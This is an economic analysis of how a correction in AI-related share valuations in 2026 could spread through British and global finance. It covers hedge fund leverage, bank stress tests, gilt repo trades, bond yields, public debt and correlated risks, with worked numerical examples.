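Treating the 40% rise in balances as a 40% rise in leverage would overstate the extra risk. Balances grow when share prices rise, and a fund whose own money has grown just as fast is no more leveraged than before. The main index of American chip shares nearly doubled in the first half of 2026. Such gains can disappear just as quickly, but the loans shrink only if the fund repays them. In November's sell-off, some funds reduced their borrowing, which added to the fall in AI shares.

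Leveraged exchange-traded funds don't need a margin call to make them sell, because they trade every day to restore their promised multiple. The amount they must sell depends on the size of that multiple:

required sales = investors' money in the fund × multiple × (multiple − 1) × percentage fall in prices

American funds of this type hold roughly $200 billion. If they all promised twice the daily movement, a 5% fall would require sales of 200 × 2 × 1 × 5% = $20 billion. If they all promised three times the movement, it would require sales of $60 billion. Investors trade hundreds of billions of dollars of American shares on an ordinary day, so the market as a whole could absorb $20 billion. The effect on a few popular AI stocks could be much larger, especially because the funds do most of this trading shortly before the market closes. The Bank compared the build-up with the one before the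 sell-off of summer 2024, when leverage substantially amplified the swings. The funds' owners, mostly small investors, would bear the losses directly.

### The planned changes to the leverage ratio

British regulators intend to relax a rule that limits how much banks can lend to hedge funds. Banks must meet two kinds of capital requirement. One weights each loan by its risk, so a safe loan needs little capital. The other, the leverage ratio, compares capital with all the bank's loans and other assets, however safe they are.

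A loan to a hedge fund usually counts as safe because the bank holds collateral. Suppose a £100 loan has a risk weight of 10% and the bank must hold capital equal to 12% of its risk-weighted loans. The bank then needs £1.20 of capital for the loan. If it must also meet a 4% leverage requirement, it needs £4, whatever the loan's risk weight. For a bank that mostly makes such loans, the leverage requirement limits growth, and loosening it makes this kind of lending cheaper.

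In July the Bank of England proposed changes to banks' leverage requirement, which the Committee and the Prudential Regulation Authority intend to consult on. The changes would abolish the countercyclical part of the requirement, which rises and falls with the countercyclical capital buffer. They would also align the extra requirement for systemically important banks with international standards and let regulators release a larger part of the total in a crisis. They are meant to help banks lend to households and businesses and to keep the gilt and repo markets working well.

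Banks could use the same room to lend to hedge funds that are buying shares, a risk the Committee acknowledged in September, according to Financial News. For banks with large trading businesses, the extra room is about 5%. A bank would gain that much if its requirement fell from 4% to 3.8%, because £100 of capital would then support about £2,630 of assets instead of £2,500.

A gain of 5% is small compared with the 40% rise in prime brokerage balances that preceded these changes. Hedge funds can also borrow from American banks, whose regulators relaxed leverage rules in 2026. The reform is therefore unlikely to determine how leveraged the share market becomes. Still, the Committee would be easing a limit on hedge fund borrowing while warning about the growth of that borrowing.

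### How much British banks could absorb

The best evidence that British banks could survive a correction comes from the 2025 Bank Capital Stress Test, which the Bank of England published in December 2025. The Bank asked the seven largest banks and building societies what they would lose in a severe global recession with high inflation. In this scenario, British output falls by 5%, unemployment rises to 8.5%, house prices drop by 28% and the Bank's interest rate reaches 8%. The lenders' combined core capital fell from 14.5% of their risk-weighted assets to a low of 11%, and none of them needed to raise more capital.

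That test was not about AI, so Bank staff modelled an AI correction separately for the July report. In their scenario, investors decide AI will be less productive and profitable than they thought. American shares fall by 45% over six quarters, and the spread that companies pay on their bonds rises by 3.5 percentage points. British GDP falls by 2.2 percentage points. The staff concluded that the economic harm was within what banks had withstood in the 2024 and 2025 tests.

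The fall in share prices in this scenario is more than twice the 20% that the IMF and Bloomberg assumed, which makes the result more reassuring. Higher credit spreads account for about half of the fall in British output, and lower share prices for about 36%. A crash that did not raise credit spreads would therefore do much less damage to Britain, which is one reason the growth of AI debt matters more than how high share prices are.

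Judging the banks by the fall in GDP is reasonable, because most of their losses in a recession come from mortgages and business loans. But it could mislead if interest rates fall after an AI correction. Rates rise sharply in the 2025 test, which increases what banks earn on their loans and helps offset their losses. The 2024 test partly addresses this problem, because it included a second scenario in which demand collapses and the Bank cuts rates close to zero.

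Profits also help banks absorb losses. Britain's four largest banks together earned about £45 billion before tax in 2024. A hedge fund's failure could still hurt one of them badly. Barclays, which has a large prime brokerage business, earned about £8 billion that year. A loss as large as Credit Suisse's on Archegos would have taken roughly half of that, though Barclays would still have made a profit.

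Banks will have slightly less capital to absorb losses. According to Faisal, the Bank set out measures in November that would cut banks' capital requirements by a further 0.3 percentage points. The stress tests suggest that banks would still have enough capital, provided the tests captured the main ways a correction could cause losses.

### What banks could lose through funds and insurers

Banks with few direct loans to AI companies may have lent to funds that are heavily invested in them, which is why the ECB did not rule out losses for euro area banks. The IMF estimated in October 2025 that American and European banks had about $4.5 trillion of exposure to non-bank financial firms, or 9% of their loans on average. Only part of that exposure is related to AI.

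When a private credit fund loses money, its investors usually bear the losses before the banks that lent to it. Suppose a fund lends $100 million to data-centre companies, using $60 million from investors and $40 million borrowed from a bank. If the companies repay only half, the fund receives $50 million, of which $40 million goes to the bank and $10 million to the investors. The bank loses money only if the companies repay less than 40 cents on the dollar.

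Those investors include insurers and pension funds, which buy long-term debt because they will be paying pensions for decades. They can usually wait out a fall in prices because most of their customers cannot withdraw money quickly, but waiting does not help if the borrower defaults. The Bank warned in July that financial firms may struggle to work out their own full exposure to AI because the money passes through so many kinds of arrangement. Outside estimates of insurers' losses would be even less reliable.

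Some banks are trying to pass on the risk. Faisal reports that Citi and JP Morgan have been marketing portfolios of AI-related loans, and that BBVA, a Spanish bank, may arrange a significant risk transfer for about €500 million it has lent to data centres. In such a deal, investors agree to cover some of the losses on loans that the bank keeps. That risk leaves the banking system if the investors use their own money, but some of it returns if they have borrowed from another bank to invest.

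Funds can also cause harm if they stop lending. In July, several private credit funds sold to small investors faced heavy withdrawal requests, and some had limited how much people could take out. A limit spares a fund from having to sell its loans cheaply, but a fund that is short of cash still cannot make new ones. By November, some private credit funds had also become more selective about AI projects, Faisal reports. A developer could then run out of money with its data centre half-built and no paying customers.

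The Bank is studying how such a squeeze might spread, through an exercise in which banks, private credit funds and other investors say how they would respond to the same downturn. Each might sensibly decide to lend less without knowing that the others had done the same.

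## Whether government bond yields would rise or fall

When shares crash, investors usually buy government bonds, which pushes bond prices up and yields down. The Committee fears that an AI correction could raise yields instead. American yields would probably fall in the first days, as they did when AI shares dropped in autumn 2026, but could then rise if losses forced hedge funds to sell bonds. Over a year or two, the direction would depend mostly on whether inflation was low enough for central banks to cut interest rates. Yields in heavily indebted countries such as France could rise from the start.

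### What would push yields down or up

| Force | Effect on yields | When it would act |
|---|---|---|
| Investors want a safe asset | Down | Hours to weeks |
| Investors expect lower central bank rates | Down | Within days, and for a year or more |
| AI companies borrow less | Down | Months to years |
| Leveraged funds have to sell bonds | Up | Days to weeks |
| Investors rush for cash | Up | Days to weeks |
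| Inflation stays high | Up | Months to years |
| Governments borrow more | Up | Years, or sooner if investors expect it |

Investors who fear a recession push yields down by buying ten-year government bonds, because the government will repay them, but those who must pay a lender tomorrow push yields up by selling the same bonds to raise the money.

The cost to taxpayers depends heavily on how long a rise in yields lasts. If gilt yields rise by one percentage point for two weeks and the government sells £10 billion of gilts in that time, its interest bill goes up by £100 million a year. If yields stay a point higher permanently, the bill eventually rises by roughly £30 billion a year, because Britain has about £3 trillion of debt to refinance. A short spike does most of its damage by bankrupting leveraged investors and making lenders unwilling to lend.

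### The search for safety in autumn 2026

In the week to 16 October, the Nasdaq 100 fell by 5.5% and the yield on the ten-year US Treasury bond fell from 5.24% to 5.09% (EconoTimes, *10-Year Treasury Yield Falls 15 Basis Points as Nasdaq-100 Slides 5.5%*, 2026). The yield fell even though two inflation reports that week were worse than expected, which would normally raise yields. On 15 October alone, it fell by 0.09 percentage points (Yardeni, *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, 2026).

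The largest move came on 22 October, when the Nasdaq Composite lost 2.6% and the ten-year yield fell by 0.19 percentage points to 4.95%, its biggest daily move since March 2023 (MarketWatch, *Treasury yields see extreme plunge. Why investors are ducking for cover*, 2026). Yields had moved that far on only 15 trading days in ten years. The fall raised the price of a bond with a duration of 8 by about 1.5%.

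Robert Tipp, head of global bonds at the asset manager PGIM Credit, told MarketWatch that investors were worried about the Middle East and France as well as AI. They had also expected several more rate rises from the Federal Reserve and now doubted them. The two-year yield, which follows expected policy rates closely, fell almost as much as the ten-year yield, so those doubts probably explain a good part of the move.

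In October, many leveraged investors were betting that bond yields would rise and prices would fall. When prices rose instead, their losses left some of them little choice but to close those bets by buying bonds. EconoTimes reported that commodity trading advisers, funds that mostly follow price trends using computer models, had cut their bets against Treasuries. Leveraged investors can therefore push yields either way, depending on which bets they hold when the shock comes.

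Yields fell again during the sell-off of 5 November, when the Thai news site RYT9 recorded a ten-year yield of 4.84% during the day.

| Date in 2026 | Shares | US ten-year yield | Source for the yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week to 16 October | Nasdaq 100 −5.5% | 5.24% to 5.09% | EconoTimes |
| 22 October | Nasdaq Composite −2.6% | 5.15% to 4.95% | MarketWatch |
| 5 November | S&P 500 −4.4% | 4.84% during the day | RYT9 |
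| 20 November | S&P 500 −3.7% | 5.04% to 4.93% | NPR |
| 2 December | Partly recovered | 5.08% | Xinhua |

Yields soon rose again after each fall. By 12 November they had reached their highest level of the month because investors again expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates to slow inflation, according to MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026). On 2 December the ten-year yield was only 0.16 percentage points lower than before the October sell-off.

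### How hedge funds borrow to hold gilts

Pension funds and insurers used to buy much of the British government's long-term debt, and they usually held it until it matured. They now buy less, so the government relies more on hedge funds, which trade over much shorter periods, according to City AM's *Bank of England sounds alarm on leveraged hedge fund bond bets*. Other countries have seen a similar change. The Bank of England's July report cites an IMF estimate that investment funds, foreign investors and households, which respond more readily to price changes, hold at least half of American, Japanese, euro area and British government debt.

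Hedge funds' net borrowing against gilts reached nearly £100 billion in November 2025, the highest since the Bank began tracking it in 2017. A small number of funds accounted for more than 90% of the total, according to Finadium's *BoE stability report highlights gilt repo, flags future leverage ratio changes*. Insurance Journal reported that these funds were mostly managed from the United States and had to renew their loans very often.

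A repo lender protects itself with a haircut, the gap between the value of the bond and the amount it lends. If the haircut is 2%, a fund can hold £100 million of gilts with £2 million of its own money. How far yields must rise to wipe out that money depends on the bond's duration:

rise in yield that wipes out the fund's money ≈ haircut ÷ duration = 2% ÷ 8 = 0.25 percentage points

Ten-year gilt yields rose by 0.74 percentage points in the first weeks of the war with Iran. Some lenders ask for no haircut, meaning they lend the full value of the gilts used as collateral, so a fund can hold gilts with almost no money of its own. A journalist asking a question at a Bank of England press conference said the head of the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, had called for an end to zero haircuts (Bank of England, 2025).

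Few funds would put up only 2% of the price of gilts and borrow the rest without protecting themselves against a rise in yields. Finadium links the borrowing at least partly to the cash-futures basis trade, in which the fund is largely protected against changes in yields. A future is a contract to trade a bond at a fixed price on a later date. Pension funds and asset managers often buy futures because futures tie up little cash, and they pay slightly too much for that convenience.

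Suppose a hedge fund buys a gilt for £100, using £2 of its own money and borrowing the rest. It also sells a future that commits it to deliver the gilt in three months for £100.30. Its borrowing costs, less the interest it receives on the gilt, come to 10p, so it makes 20p, a 10% return on its £2. If yields rise, it loses on the gilt and gains about as much on the future.

The trade's main weakness is its reliance on borrowing. A fund with £200 million of its own money can hold £10 billion of gilts at a 2% haircut. If lenders become nervous and raise the haircut to 4%, the fund must find another £200 million or sell £5 billion of gilts, even if yields haven't moved. The fund can also run short of cash when bond prices rise, because it must pay its losses on the futures every day but gets no cash from its gains on the gilts until it sells them or borrows more against them.

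Other funds bet on the direction of interest rates, with less protection. When the war began, several of them held similar positions in short-dated bonds. The Bank of England's March record shows how yields had moved by the time the Committee met:

| Rise in yield since before the war | Two-year bonds | Ten-year bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1.00 points | 0.74 points |
| Germany | 0.72 points | 0.43 points |
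| United States | 0.61 points | 0.47 points |

Hedge funds had cut their net borrowing against gilts by £19 billion, or 21%, to £74 billion. Bailey (2026), in *Financial Stability Report Press Conference*, said that this borrowing was about 40% below its December level by mid-April and began rising again at the end of May. The Bank found that the funds' sales had amplified the rise in British yields, but did not say by how much. Yields rose more in Britain than in the United States, but the difference does not measure the effect of the sales, because Britain also depends more on imported energy.

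Trouble can also start abroad, as it did in September, when comments from the European Central Bank caused losses that pushed hedge funds out of bets on British interest rates, according to Becker (2026, *Hedge funds reload UK rates bets after euro-led rout*). The funds were slowly returning to those bets a few days before the Committee met.

### How losses on shares could lead to sales of gilts

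A fall in shares could force hedge funds to sell gilts. It could also lead banks to lend less to funds in general, as the Committee noted in March.

Suppose the fund with £10 billion of gilts also owns AI shares bought with borrowed money. The shares fall, and its broker demands £40 million. If the fund takes this from the £200 million behind its gilts, £160 million remains. At a 2% haircut, that supports only £8 billion of gilts, so the fund has to sell £2 billion of them. Each pound it moves to cover losses on shares leads to £50 of gilt sales, because the gilt position is 50 times the money behind it.

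Such selling would spread across countries. According to the March record, the most leveraged funds in gilts also borrow heavily against American and European government bonds. A fund that needs cash can reduce all three positions on the same day. The Committee warned in December 2025 that forced sales could start "a feedback loop of further forced selling", City AM reports.

The example overstates the usual effect. Large funds keep spare cash and often limit how far one trading team's losses can affect another's. Falling yields would also help funds with unhedged bonds, whose gains would offset some of their losses on shares. Forced sales of gilts are therefore more likely if lenders raise haircuts or if something such as bad inflation news stops yields from falling when share prices fall.

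The Bank's staff did not test this outcome. In the AI correction they modelled for the July report, the Treasury and gilt markets continued to work well. The Bank acknowledged that the consequences could have been worse if those markets had come under pressure, so its finding that British banks could cope with an AI correction partly depends on orderly bond markets.

### What a correction would do to public debt

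The fiscal route is slower. It depends on how a government's debt grows relative to national income:

change in debt ratio ≈ (interest rate − growth rate) × debt ratio − primary balance

The primary balance is the government's surplus before it pays interest, and is negative if there is a deficit.

Suppose that government debt equals 100% of national income, the budget balances before interest payments, and the interest rate and the growth rate are both 4%. Investors then lose faith in AI's contribution to growth, the interest rate rises to 5% and growth falls to 3%. With a gap of two percentage points between the rates, the ratio of debt to national income eventually rises by about two percentage points a year. To stop the rise, the government would have to raise taxes or cut spending by about 2% of national income, which in Britain would be more than £60 billion a year.

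Half of this effect is immediate, because slower growth reduces the national income against which all the debt is measured. The other half takes years, because the higher interest rate applies only to new borrowing. If the government refinances a tenth of its debt each year, the extra interest costs about 0.1% of national income in the first year and reaches 1% after ten years. Governments have shifted to shorter bonds, which the Bank of England attributes partly to a higher term premium on long ones. This saves money now but makes the extra interest costs arrive sooner.

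France starts from a worse position. Its debt is 119% of national income and it expects a deficit of 5.4% in 2026, according to *First the unrest, then the slap from the markets* (Williams, 2026). If national income grows by 3% a year, including inflation, this deficit raises the debt ratio by about 1.8 points (5.4 − 0.03 × 119). If growth is 2%, the ratio rises by 3 points.

Lenders would probably not charge governments much more for the extra debt caused by a temporary slump. In the IMF's scenario, US output is 1.8% lower by 2028. With debt at about 100% of national income, that raises the ratio of debt to income by nearly two percentage points, and weaker tax receipts might bring the total to three. The US Congressional Budget Office uses a rule of thumb that each extra point adds about 0.02 percentage points to interest rates, so three points would add about 0.06.

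Cuts in the policy rate could easily outweigh that. If the Federal Reserve cut its rate by two percentage points for three years, the average policy rate over ten years would be 0.6 percentage points lower, and the ten-year yield should fall by about as much.

A lasting disappointment in growth would add more to government debt. If growth were half a percentage point lower every year for ten years, output would end up 5% lower, which would raise a debt ratio of 100% by about five points. If taxes are 40% of national income and the government keeps to its spending plans, lost revenue would add roughly another ten. By the same rule of thumb, those 15 points of debt would add 0.3 points to yields. Slower growth also tends to lower interest rates, because companies have fewer profitable projects to borrow for, and that would offset some of the increase.

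These calculations make the Committee's fiscal argument look weak for the United States, but they rely on an average. Lenders may ignore rising debt for years and then react suddenly, as they did in the euro area in 2010 and 2011. The argument is strongest for a heavily indebted country that permanently loses growth while inflation prevents its central bank from cutting rates.

### Five episodes in bond markets

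| Episode | Shares | Government bond yields |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–03 | S&P 500 −49% from March 2000 to October 2002 | US ten-year from 6.2% to 3.6% over the same period |
| March 2020 | S&P 500 −34% in about five weeks | US ten-year from 1.6% to 0.5%, then up to 1.2% |
| September 2022 | FTSE 100 about −2% | UK thirty-year from 3.8% to about 5% within a week |
| April 2025 | S&P 500 −12% in four days | US ten-year from 4.2% to 4.0%, then up to 4.5% |
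| October 2026 | Nasdaq −2.6% on 22 October | French ten-year up to 5.1%, US ten-year down to 4.95% |

Among past crashes, the dot-com crash is the most similar in cause to an AI correction, and bond yields fell for three years. The US budget went from a surplus of over 2% of national income in 2000 to a deficit of over 3% in 2003, but lower policy rates mattered far more to bond investors than the extra borrowing. The Federal Reserve was still raising its rate in May 2000, two months after shares peaked, so the prospect of another rise in December 2026 does not rule out large cuts later. However, public debt was much lower then, and no energy shock on the scale of 2026's was keeping inflation high.

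In March 2020, the pandemic led investors first to buy Treasuries, then to sell them for about nine days while shares were still falling. Companies and investment funds needed cash, foreign central banks sold dollar bonds, and hedge funds unwound basis trades as their costs rose. Yields fell back after the Federal Reserve began buying bonds on a huge scale. This is the best evidence that a severe shock can overcome the safe-haven effect even in the world's largest bond market, but the pandemic stopped much of the world economy at once, which an AI correction would not do.

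The British crisis of September 2022 began without a fall in shares. Gilt yields rose after the government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them. Many pension schemes held gilts through liability-driven investment funds, which borrowed to buy extra gilts. Lenders demanded more cash, the funds sold gilts to raise it, and yields rose further until the Bank of England stepped in. Bank staff later estimated that forced sales caused at least half of the fall in gilt prices.

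These pension-linked funds now hold more cash to protect against such a rise, and in March 2026 the Committee found that they had coped well with the war's effect on gilts. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the Bank considered the gilt market sturdier than a few years earlier. Hedge funds' borrowing has become the larger worry.

Inflation caused a much broader problem in 2022. The S&P 500 fell by about a quarter between January and mid-October, and the US ten-year yield rose from 1.6% to 3.9%, because the Federal Reserve was raising rates quickly. Investors who held bonds as protection lost money on them too. If high inflation continues into 2027, an AI correction could also combine falling share prices with rising yields for a while.

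In April 2025, President Trump announced tariffs much higher than investors had expected. Treasury yields fell for two days and then rose by almost half a percentage point in a week. Hedge funds were closing leveraged bond trades, and some investors feared that tariffs would raise inflation or drive foreigners away from American assets. The dollar fell, which is unusual when investors are frightened. Shares recovered sharply when Trump paused most of the tariffs on 9 April, but yields continued to rise for two more days.

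Investors may not treat all government bonds as safe. On 22 October 2026, the day of the largest drop in American yields, the French ten-year yield rose by 0.115 points to 5.11%, after touching its highest level since July 2002. The gap between French and German yields was at its widest since November 2011, during the euro area debt crisis, according to Reuters' *French debt risk premium reaches euro zone sovereign crisis levels* (2026). Investors were worried about street protests, next year's presidential election and the government's difficulty in passing a budget.

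AI did not cause the French sell-off, but a correction could make investors look harder at other governments' debts. Giada Giani, an economist at Citi, told Reuters that many people think Europe is better equipped for a crisis than it was 15 years ago, but that renewed Euroscepticism could hinder a joint response. Gilt investors worry more about inflation than default, but that does not guarantee low yields, as 2022 showed.

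### Why yields were already high in 2026

The US ten-year yield was 5.08% on 2 December. The German yield was about 3.4% in late October, judging by the gap with France. By June, Japan's ten-year yield had reached levels last seen in 1997, partly because the Bank of Japan was moving away from years of very low interest rates.

The Bank of England attributes much of the rise in yields since February to the war. Higher energy prices raised inflation, and investors expected central banks to raise interest rates in response. The Bank had raised its rate by late November, and investors put the chance of another increase in December at about 80%, according to 中财网. Public debt is also rising in many countries. Governments are selling record amounts of bonds and face demands to spend more on defence, ageing populations and climate change.

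AI investment may be another cause of higher yields. In November, according to Morningstar, the Bank suggested that this investment could raise real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation). Companies building data centres compete with governments, home buyers and other companies for the world's savings, so borrowing becomes more expensive unless people save more.

The economist Robin Brooks (2026) argues in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* that investors want a higher return on long-term American bonds because the government borrows too much, and that AI has little to do with it. He treats the sell-off of early November as a natural experiment. Investors suddenly expected tighter limits on data centres, so if AI had been raising long-term yields, those yields should have fallen.

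Brooks looked at the ten-year yield that investors expect in ten years' time, which is largely unaffected by the current outlook for interest rates. Analysts can calculate it from current bond yields. On 20 November, twenty-year Treasuries yielded 5.42% and ten-year Treasuries 5.01%, according to Dow Jones' *U.S. Treasury Yields Fall as Investors Seek Safe-Haven Assets* (2026). A twenty-year yield is roughly the average of the yields for its two decades, so the yield for the second decade must be about 5.8% (2 × 5.42 − 5.01).

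In the week of the sell-off, two-year and ten-year yields fell, but this forward yield did not. The same calculation gives a similar result for the morning of 20 November. The ten-year yield had fallen by 0.044 percentage points and the twenty-year yield by 0.032, so the forward yield had fallen by only about 0.02. Demand for safety seems to have had little effect on the yield investors required for lending to the US government in the more distant future.

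This is useful evidence that worries about deficits are keeping long-term yields up, but it does not rule out AI as a cause. A fall in share prices does not immediately reduce borrowing, and hyperscalers still had data centres to pay for. The election that set off the sell-off may also have changed investors' views of taxes and public spending. At the end of the same week, on 6 November, jobs figures showing 165,000 new jobs instead of the expected 70,000 pushed up short-term yields.

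Brooks also points out that companies are borrowing far less, relative to their own savings, than they did in the early 2000s, while government borrowing is unusually large. The figures partly support him, since the US government borrows nearly $2 trillion a year, about six times what hyperscalers are expected to raise from bonds in 2026. But the US deficit was already about that large in 2024, while hyperscalers' capital spending has roughly doubled in a year to about $800 billion. Even the spending they fund with their own cash uses money that shareholders could have lent to someone else. AI could therefore explain some of the recent rise in yields even if deficits explain more of their level.

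If AI investment has raised real interest rates, the end of the boom would lower governments' borrowing costs just as their tax receipts weakened. If Brooks is right, long-term yields would stay high even after data-centre builders stopped borrowing, and governments would have to refinance their debts at those rates while growth was weaker.

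## Whether several risks would strike at once, and whether the authorities could respond

High energy prices make a correction in AI valuations, a fall in government bond prices and heavy losses on risky loans each more likely, so the three are more likely to coincide than if they were unrelated. The Bank of England has good tools for keeping banks lending and for calming a panic in the gilt market. Britain is less able to respond to a recession at present, because inflation limits how far the Bank can cut interest rates and high public debt limits how much the government can spend.

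### Why risks coincide

Several financial risks can strike at once because a common shock hits several weak points or because stress in one market spreads to others. The difference matters because measures that stop stress from spreading don't protect against a common shock. For example, a limit on hedge funds' borrowing may stop losses on shares from causing sales of gilts, but it cannot stop an oil shock from hurting both.

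| Weak point | How expensive energy hurts it | How trouble there spreads |
|---|---|---|
| AI valuations | Higher interest rates make distant profits worth less today, and chip factories and data centres pay more for power | Funds with losses on shares sell government bonds, and lenders to data centres lose money |
| Government debt | Inflation raises yields while slower growth reduces tax receipts | Companies pay more to borrow, and funds with losses on bonds sell other assets |
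| Risky credit | Borrowers' interest bills rise while their sales weaken | Banks and funds lend less, including to AI companies |

Private credit's connection to AI is more complicated than the table shows. Its funds have lent to data-centre builders, who need AI to succeed, and to software companies that AI could put out of business. In March 2026 the Bank of England reported that worries about software loans had already made investors more nervous about these funds. Bad news about AI would hurt the data-centre loans but might help the software loans, so an AI correction need not damage all of private credit. But high interest rates hurt both groups of borrowers.

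### The energy shock as a common cause

After the war with Iran began in late February 2026, ships almost stopped using the Strait of Hormuz, the main sea route for the Gulf's oil and gas. In the first month, oil at times cost over 60% more than before the war, and natural gas in Britain and Europe over 70% more. Prices fell after the June memorandum between the United States and Iran, then rose again. Brent crude, the international benchmark, cost about $91 a barrel on 26 November, according to Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026). Oil averaged around $68 a barrel in the decade before the war.

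A rise in energy prices makes an importing country poorer and raises its inflation at the same time. Suppose a country spends 3% of its income on imported energy and the price rises by half. Unless it uses less, it must send another 1.5% of its income abroad, leaving its people that much less to spend at home. Petrol and heating become more expensive immediately. The Bank of England noted in July that food and manufactured goods take longer to reflect higher energy costs, so inflation can persist after oil has become cheaper.

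In an ordinary recession, weak spending brings inflation down and the central bank cuts its rate, so government bonds gain value and struggling borrowers pay less interest. An energy shock takes away much of that relief because the central bank may have to raise its rate while the economy slows.

A further escalation could do more damage than the first months of the war. Governments released oil from strategic reserves and Asian customers used less, which softened the initial shock. The Bank warned in July that both responses might help less a second time.

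Energy prices alone have not brought AI shares down, however. American shares reached a record on 6 October, when energy was expensive again. Most of the big AI companies are American, and the war hurts the American economy less than Britain's because the United States exports more energy than it imports. Energy prices affect AI valuations mainly through interest rates, and investors can ignore higher rates for a long time if profits are growing fast enough.

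### What a common cause does to the odds

A common cause can make several crises much more likely to strike in the same year. Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI correction, a government bond crisis and a wave of bad loans each have a 10% chance in a given year. If they are independent, the chance of all three in the same year is 10% × 10% × 10% = 0.1%, or about once in a thousand years.

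Now suppose that one year in ten is a bad year, perhaps because of an energy shock. In a bad year each risk has a 55% chance, and in other years a 5% chance. Each risk still has the same average chance:

10% × 55% + 90% × 5% = 10%

But the chance that all three occur together is now

10% × (55%)³ + 90% × (5%)³ ≈ 1.7%

or about once in 60 years.

| Risks that occur in one year | If independent | With a common cause |
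|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9% | 78.1% |
| One | 24.3% | 15.5% |
| Two | 2.7% | 4.7% |
| All three | 0.1% | 1.7% |

The common cause makes both very bad years and completely quiet years more frequent. A bank manager who judged the danger by counting quiet years would therefore feel safer with the common cause than without it, even though the danger would be greater.

In this example, none of the risks causes another. Yet if an AI correction occurs, the chance of a bond crisis in the same year is 32.5% rather than the usual 10%, because the correction is a sign that this is probably a bad year. If losses can also spread between markets, the chance is even higher.

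Small changes in the common cause have a large effect on the joint risk. If bad years became twice as frequent, the chance of each risk would rise by half, from 10% to 15%, but the chance of all three together would double to 3.3%. The Committee's claim that joint trouble has become more likely could therefore be true even if the chance of an AI correction has risen only modestly. There is too little historical data to estimate these chances well.

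### Why losses together can exceed the sum

Suppose, again using invented figures, that a bank can lose £10 billion before it has to shrink. An AI correction, turmoil in bond markets and bad company loans would each cost it £4 billion. The bank can bear any two of these losses and keep lending, but all three would cost £12 billion and leave it £2 billion short. If it needs £12 of capital for every £100 of risk-weighted loans, it must then shed nearly £17 billion of those loans or raise new capital. If it sheds loans, even companies with no connection to AI or government bonds may struggle to borrow.

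Markets can absorb only so much selling at once. When shares fall and bonds hold their value, a pension fund can sell some bonds and buy cheap shares, which helps to stop the fall. When both fall, it has nothing to sell at a good price. The dealers who buy what others are selling also have limited money, which they must spread across shares, gilts and company bonds.

Combined losses can also be smaller than the sum of the losses from each shock alone. Some companies would go bankrupt from either high interest rates or lost AI orders, and adding the separate losses counts those companies twice. An AI correction would reduce demand for electricity and metals, which would ease inflation. The OECD's December scenario combined expensive energy with falling share prices, and its loss of output was only slightly larger than the IMF's estimate for an AI correction without an energy shock. This is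 mildly reassuring, but models of the world economy are poor at representing forced sales and banks that suddenly stop lending.

Andrew Bailey asked firms in December 2025 to test themselves against losses that are "greater, or more correlated, than in the past", according to The Standard's *Bank of England sees greater financial risks from AI and lending*. The Bank's own tests do not fully cover this risk, because its 2025 stress test was not about AI, and the gilt market kept working normally in the AI correction its staff modelled in July.

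### Whether the links have tightened

More money now connects the markets. Repo dealers' net lending to key non-bank firms has roughly doubled since 2023, from £100 billion to £200 billion, according to Hedgeweek's *BoE targets hedge fund leverage with proposed gilt repo reforms*. Private markets, which include private credit and private equity, grew from about $3 trillion in 2008 to $18 trillion in 2025 and have never been through a deep recession at that size. AI companies now borrow in almost every part of the credit market.

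The clearest recent case of stress spreading through shared investors came from France. Hedgeweek reports that in September and October 2026, some hedge fund managers lost money on large holdings of French government bonds and reduced their positions elsewhere, including in gilt repo. They did so even though British public finances had not changed. The effect on gilts was small, so the episode is evidence that stress can spread this way, but not that it is dangerous when it does.

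Research gives good reason to take shared ownership seriously. Miguel Antón and Christopher Polk, in *Connected Stocks* (2014), found that two American companies' shares moved together more when the same mutual funds owned both, after allowing for similarities between the businesses. They also examined a 2003 scandal that led investors to withdraw money from certain fund companies. The withdrawals had nothing to do with the businesses whose shares the funds owned, which strengthened the case that shared ownership caused the shares to move together. The funds they studied mostly didn't use borrowed money. Hedge funds do, so the effect could be stronger among markets in which the same hedge funds invest.

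A higher correlation between two markets in a crisis is weaker evidence of a tighter link than it seems, because larger price movements can raise the correlation by themselves. Suppose gilt prices always move half as far as French bond prices, plus a random movement of their own of about 1%. If French prices typically move by 1%, the correlation between the two markets is 0.45, where 1 means they move in perfect step. If French prices start to move by 3%, the correlation rises to 0.83, although the link between the markets hasn't changed. Kristin Forbes and Roberto Rigobon, in *No Contagion, Only Interdependence* (2002), corrected for this effect in three crises, including the 1987 crash, and found almost no increase in the links between national share markets.

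The Bank relies mostly on data about who has lent to whom, which avoids this problem. These data provide fairly strong evidence that losses have more ways to spread, but they cannot show how much would spread. Spillovers from the autumn's sell-offs were limited, which suggests that moderate losses do not spread far.

### The objection that such warnings rarely come true

Since March 2026, the Committee has warned that several weaknesses could crystallise together, but they have not, despite several shocks. The British financial system coped with the war, the French sell-off and November's fall in AI shares. A sceptic can add that officials have a reason to warn too often, because the public blames them for missing a crisis but soon forgets false alarms.

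A quiet year is weak evidence about how likely a rare event is. Suppose one person puts the yearly chance of a joint crisis at 2% and another puts it at 10%. They would expect a quiet year with 98% and 90% probability respectively, so a quiet year only slightly favours the lower estimate. An observer who began undecided between the two would need about 35 quiet years in a row to favour the lower one by twenty to one.

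That reply protects the Committee from being proved wrong, but only the evidence about leverage, debt and energy can give anyone a reason to believe the warning. Some warnings also lead to precautions that prevent the harm. Similarly, the extra cash that pension-linked funds have held since the 2022 gilt crisis helped them in March 2026.

A sharper version of the objection is that the Committee has been warning that several risks could strike at once while keeping the capital buffer unchanged and supporting lower requirements for banks. If it thought the danger was growing, one might expect it to ask banks for more capital.

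### The capital buffer

The Committee says the countercyclical capital buffer is meant to cover losses on British lending. The Bank of England kept the rate at 2% in June, explaining that British households and companies had low debts and that banks showed no sign of restricting loans to protect their capital. The buffer is a poor tool against risks from abroad, because a higher rate would apply to a mortgage in Leeds but not to a loan to an American hedge fund. A higher rate would also make borrowing in Britain more expensive when the economy already faces high energy costs.

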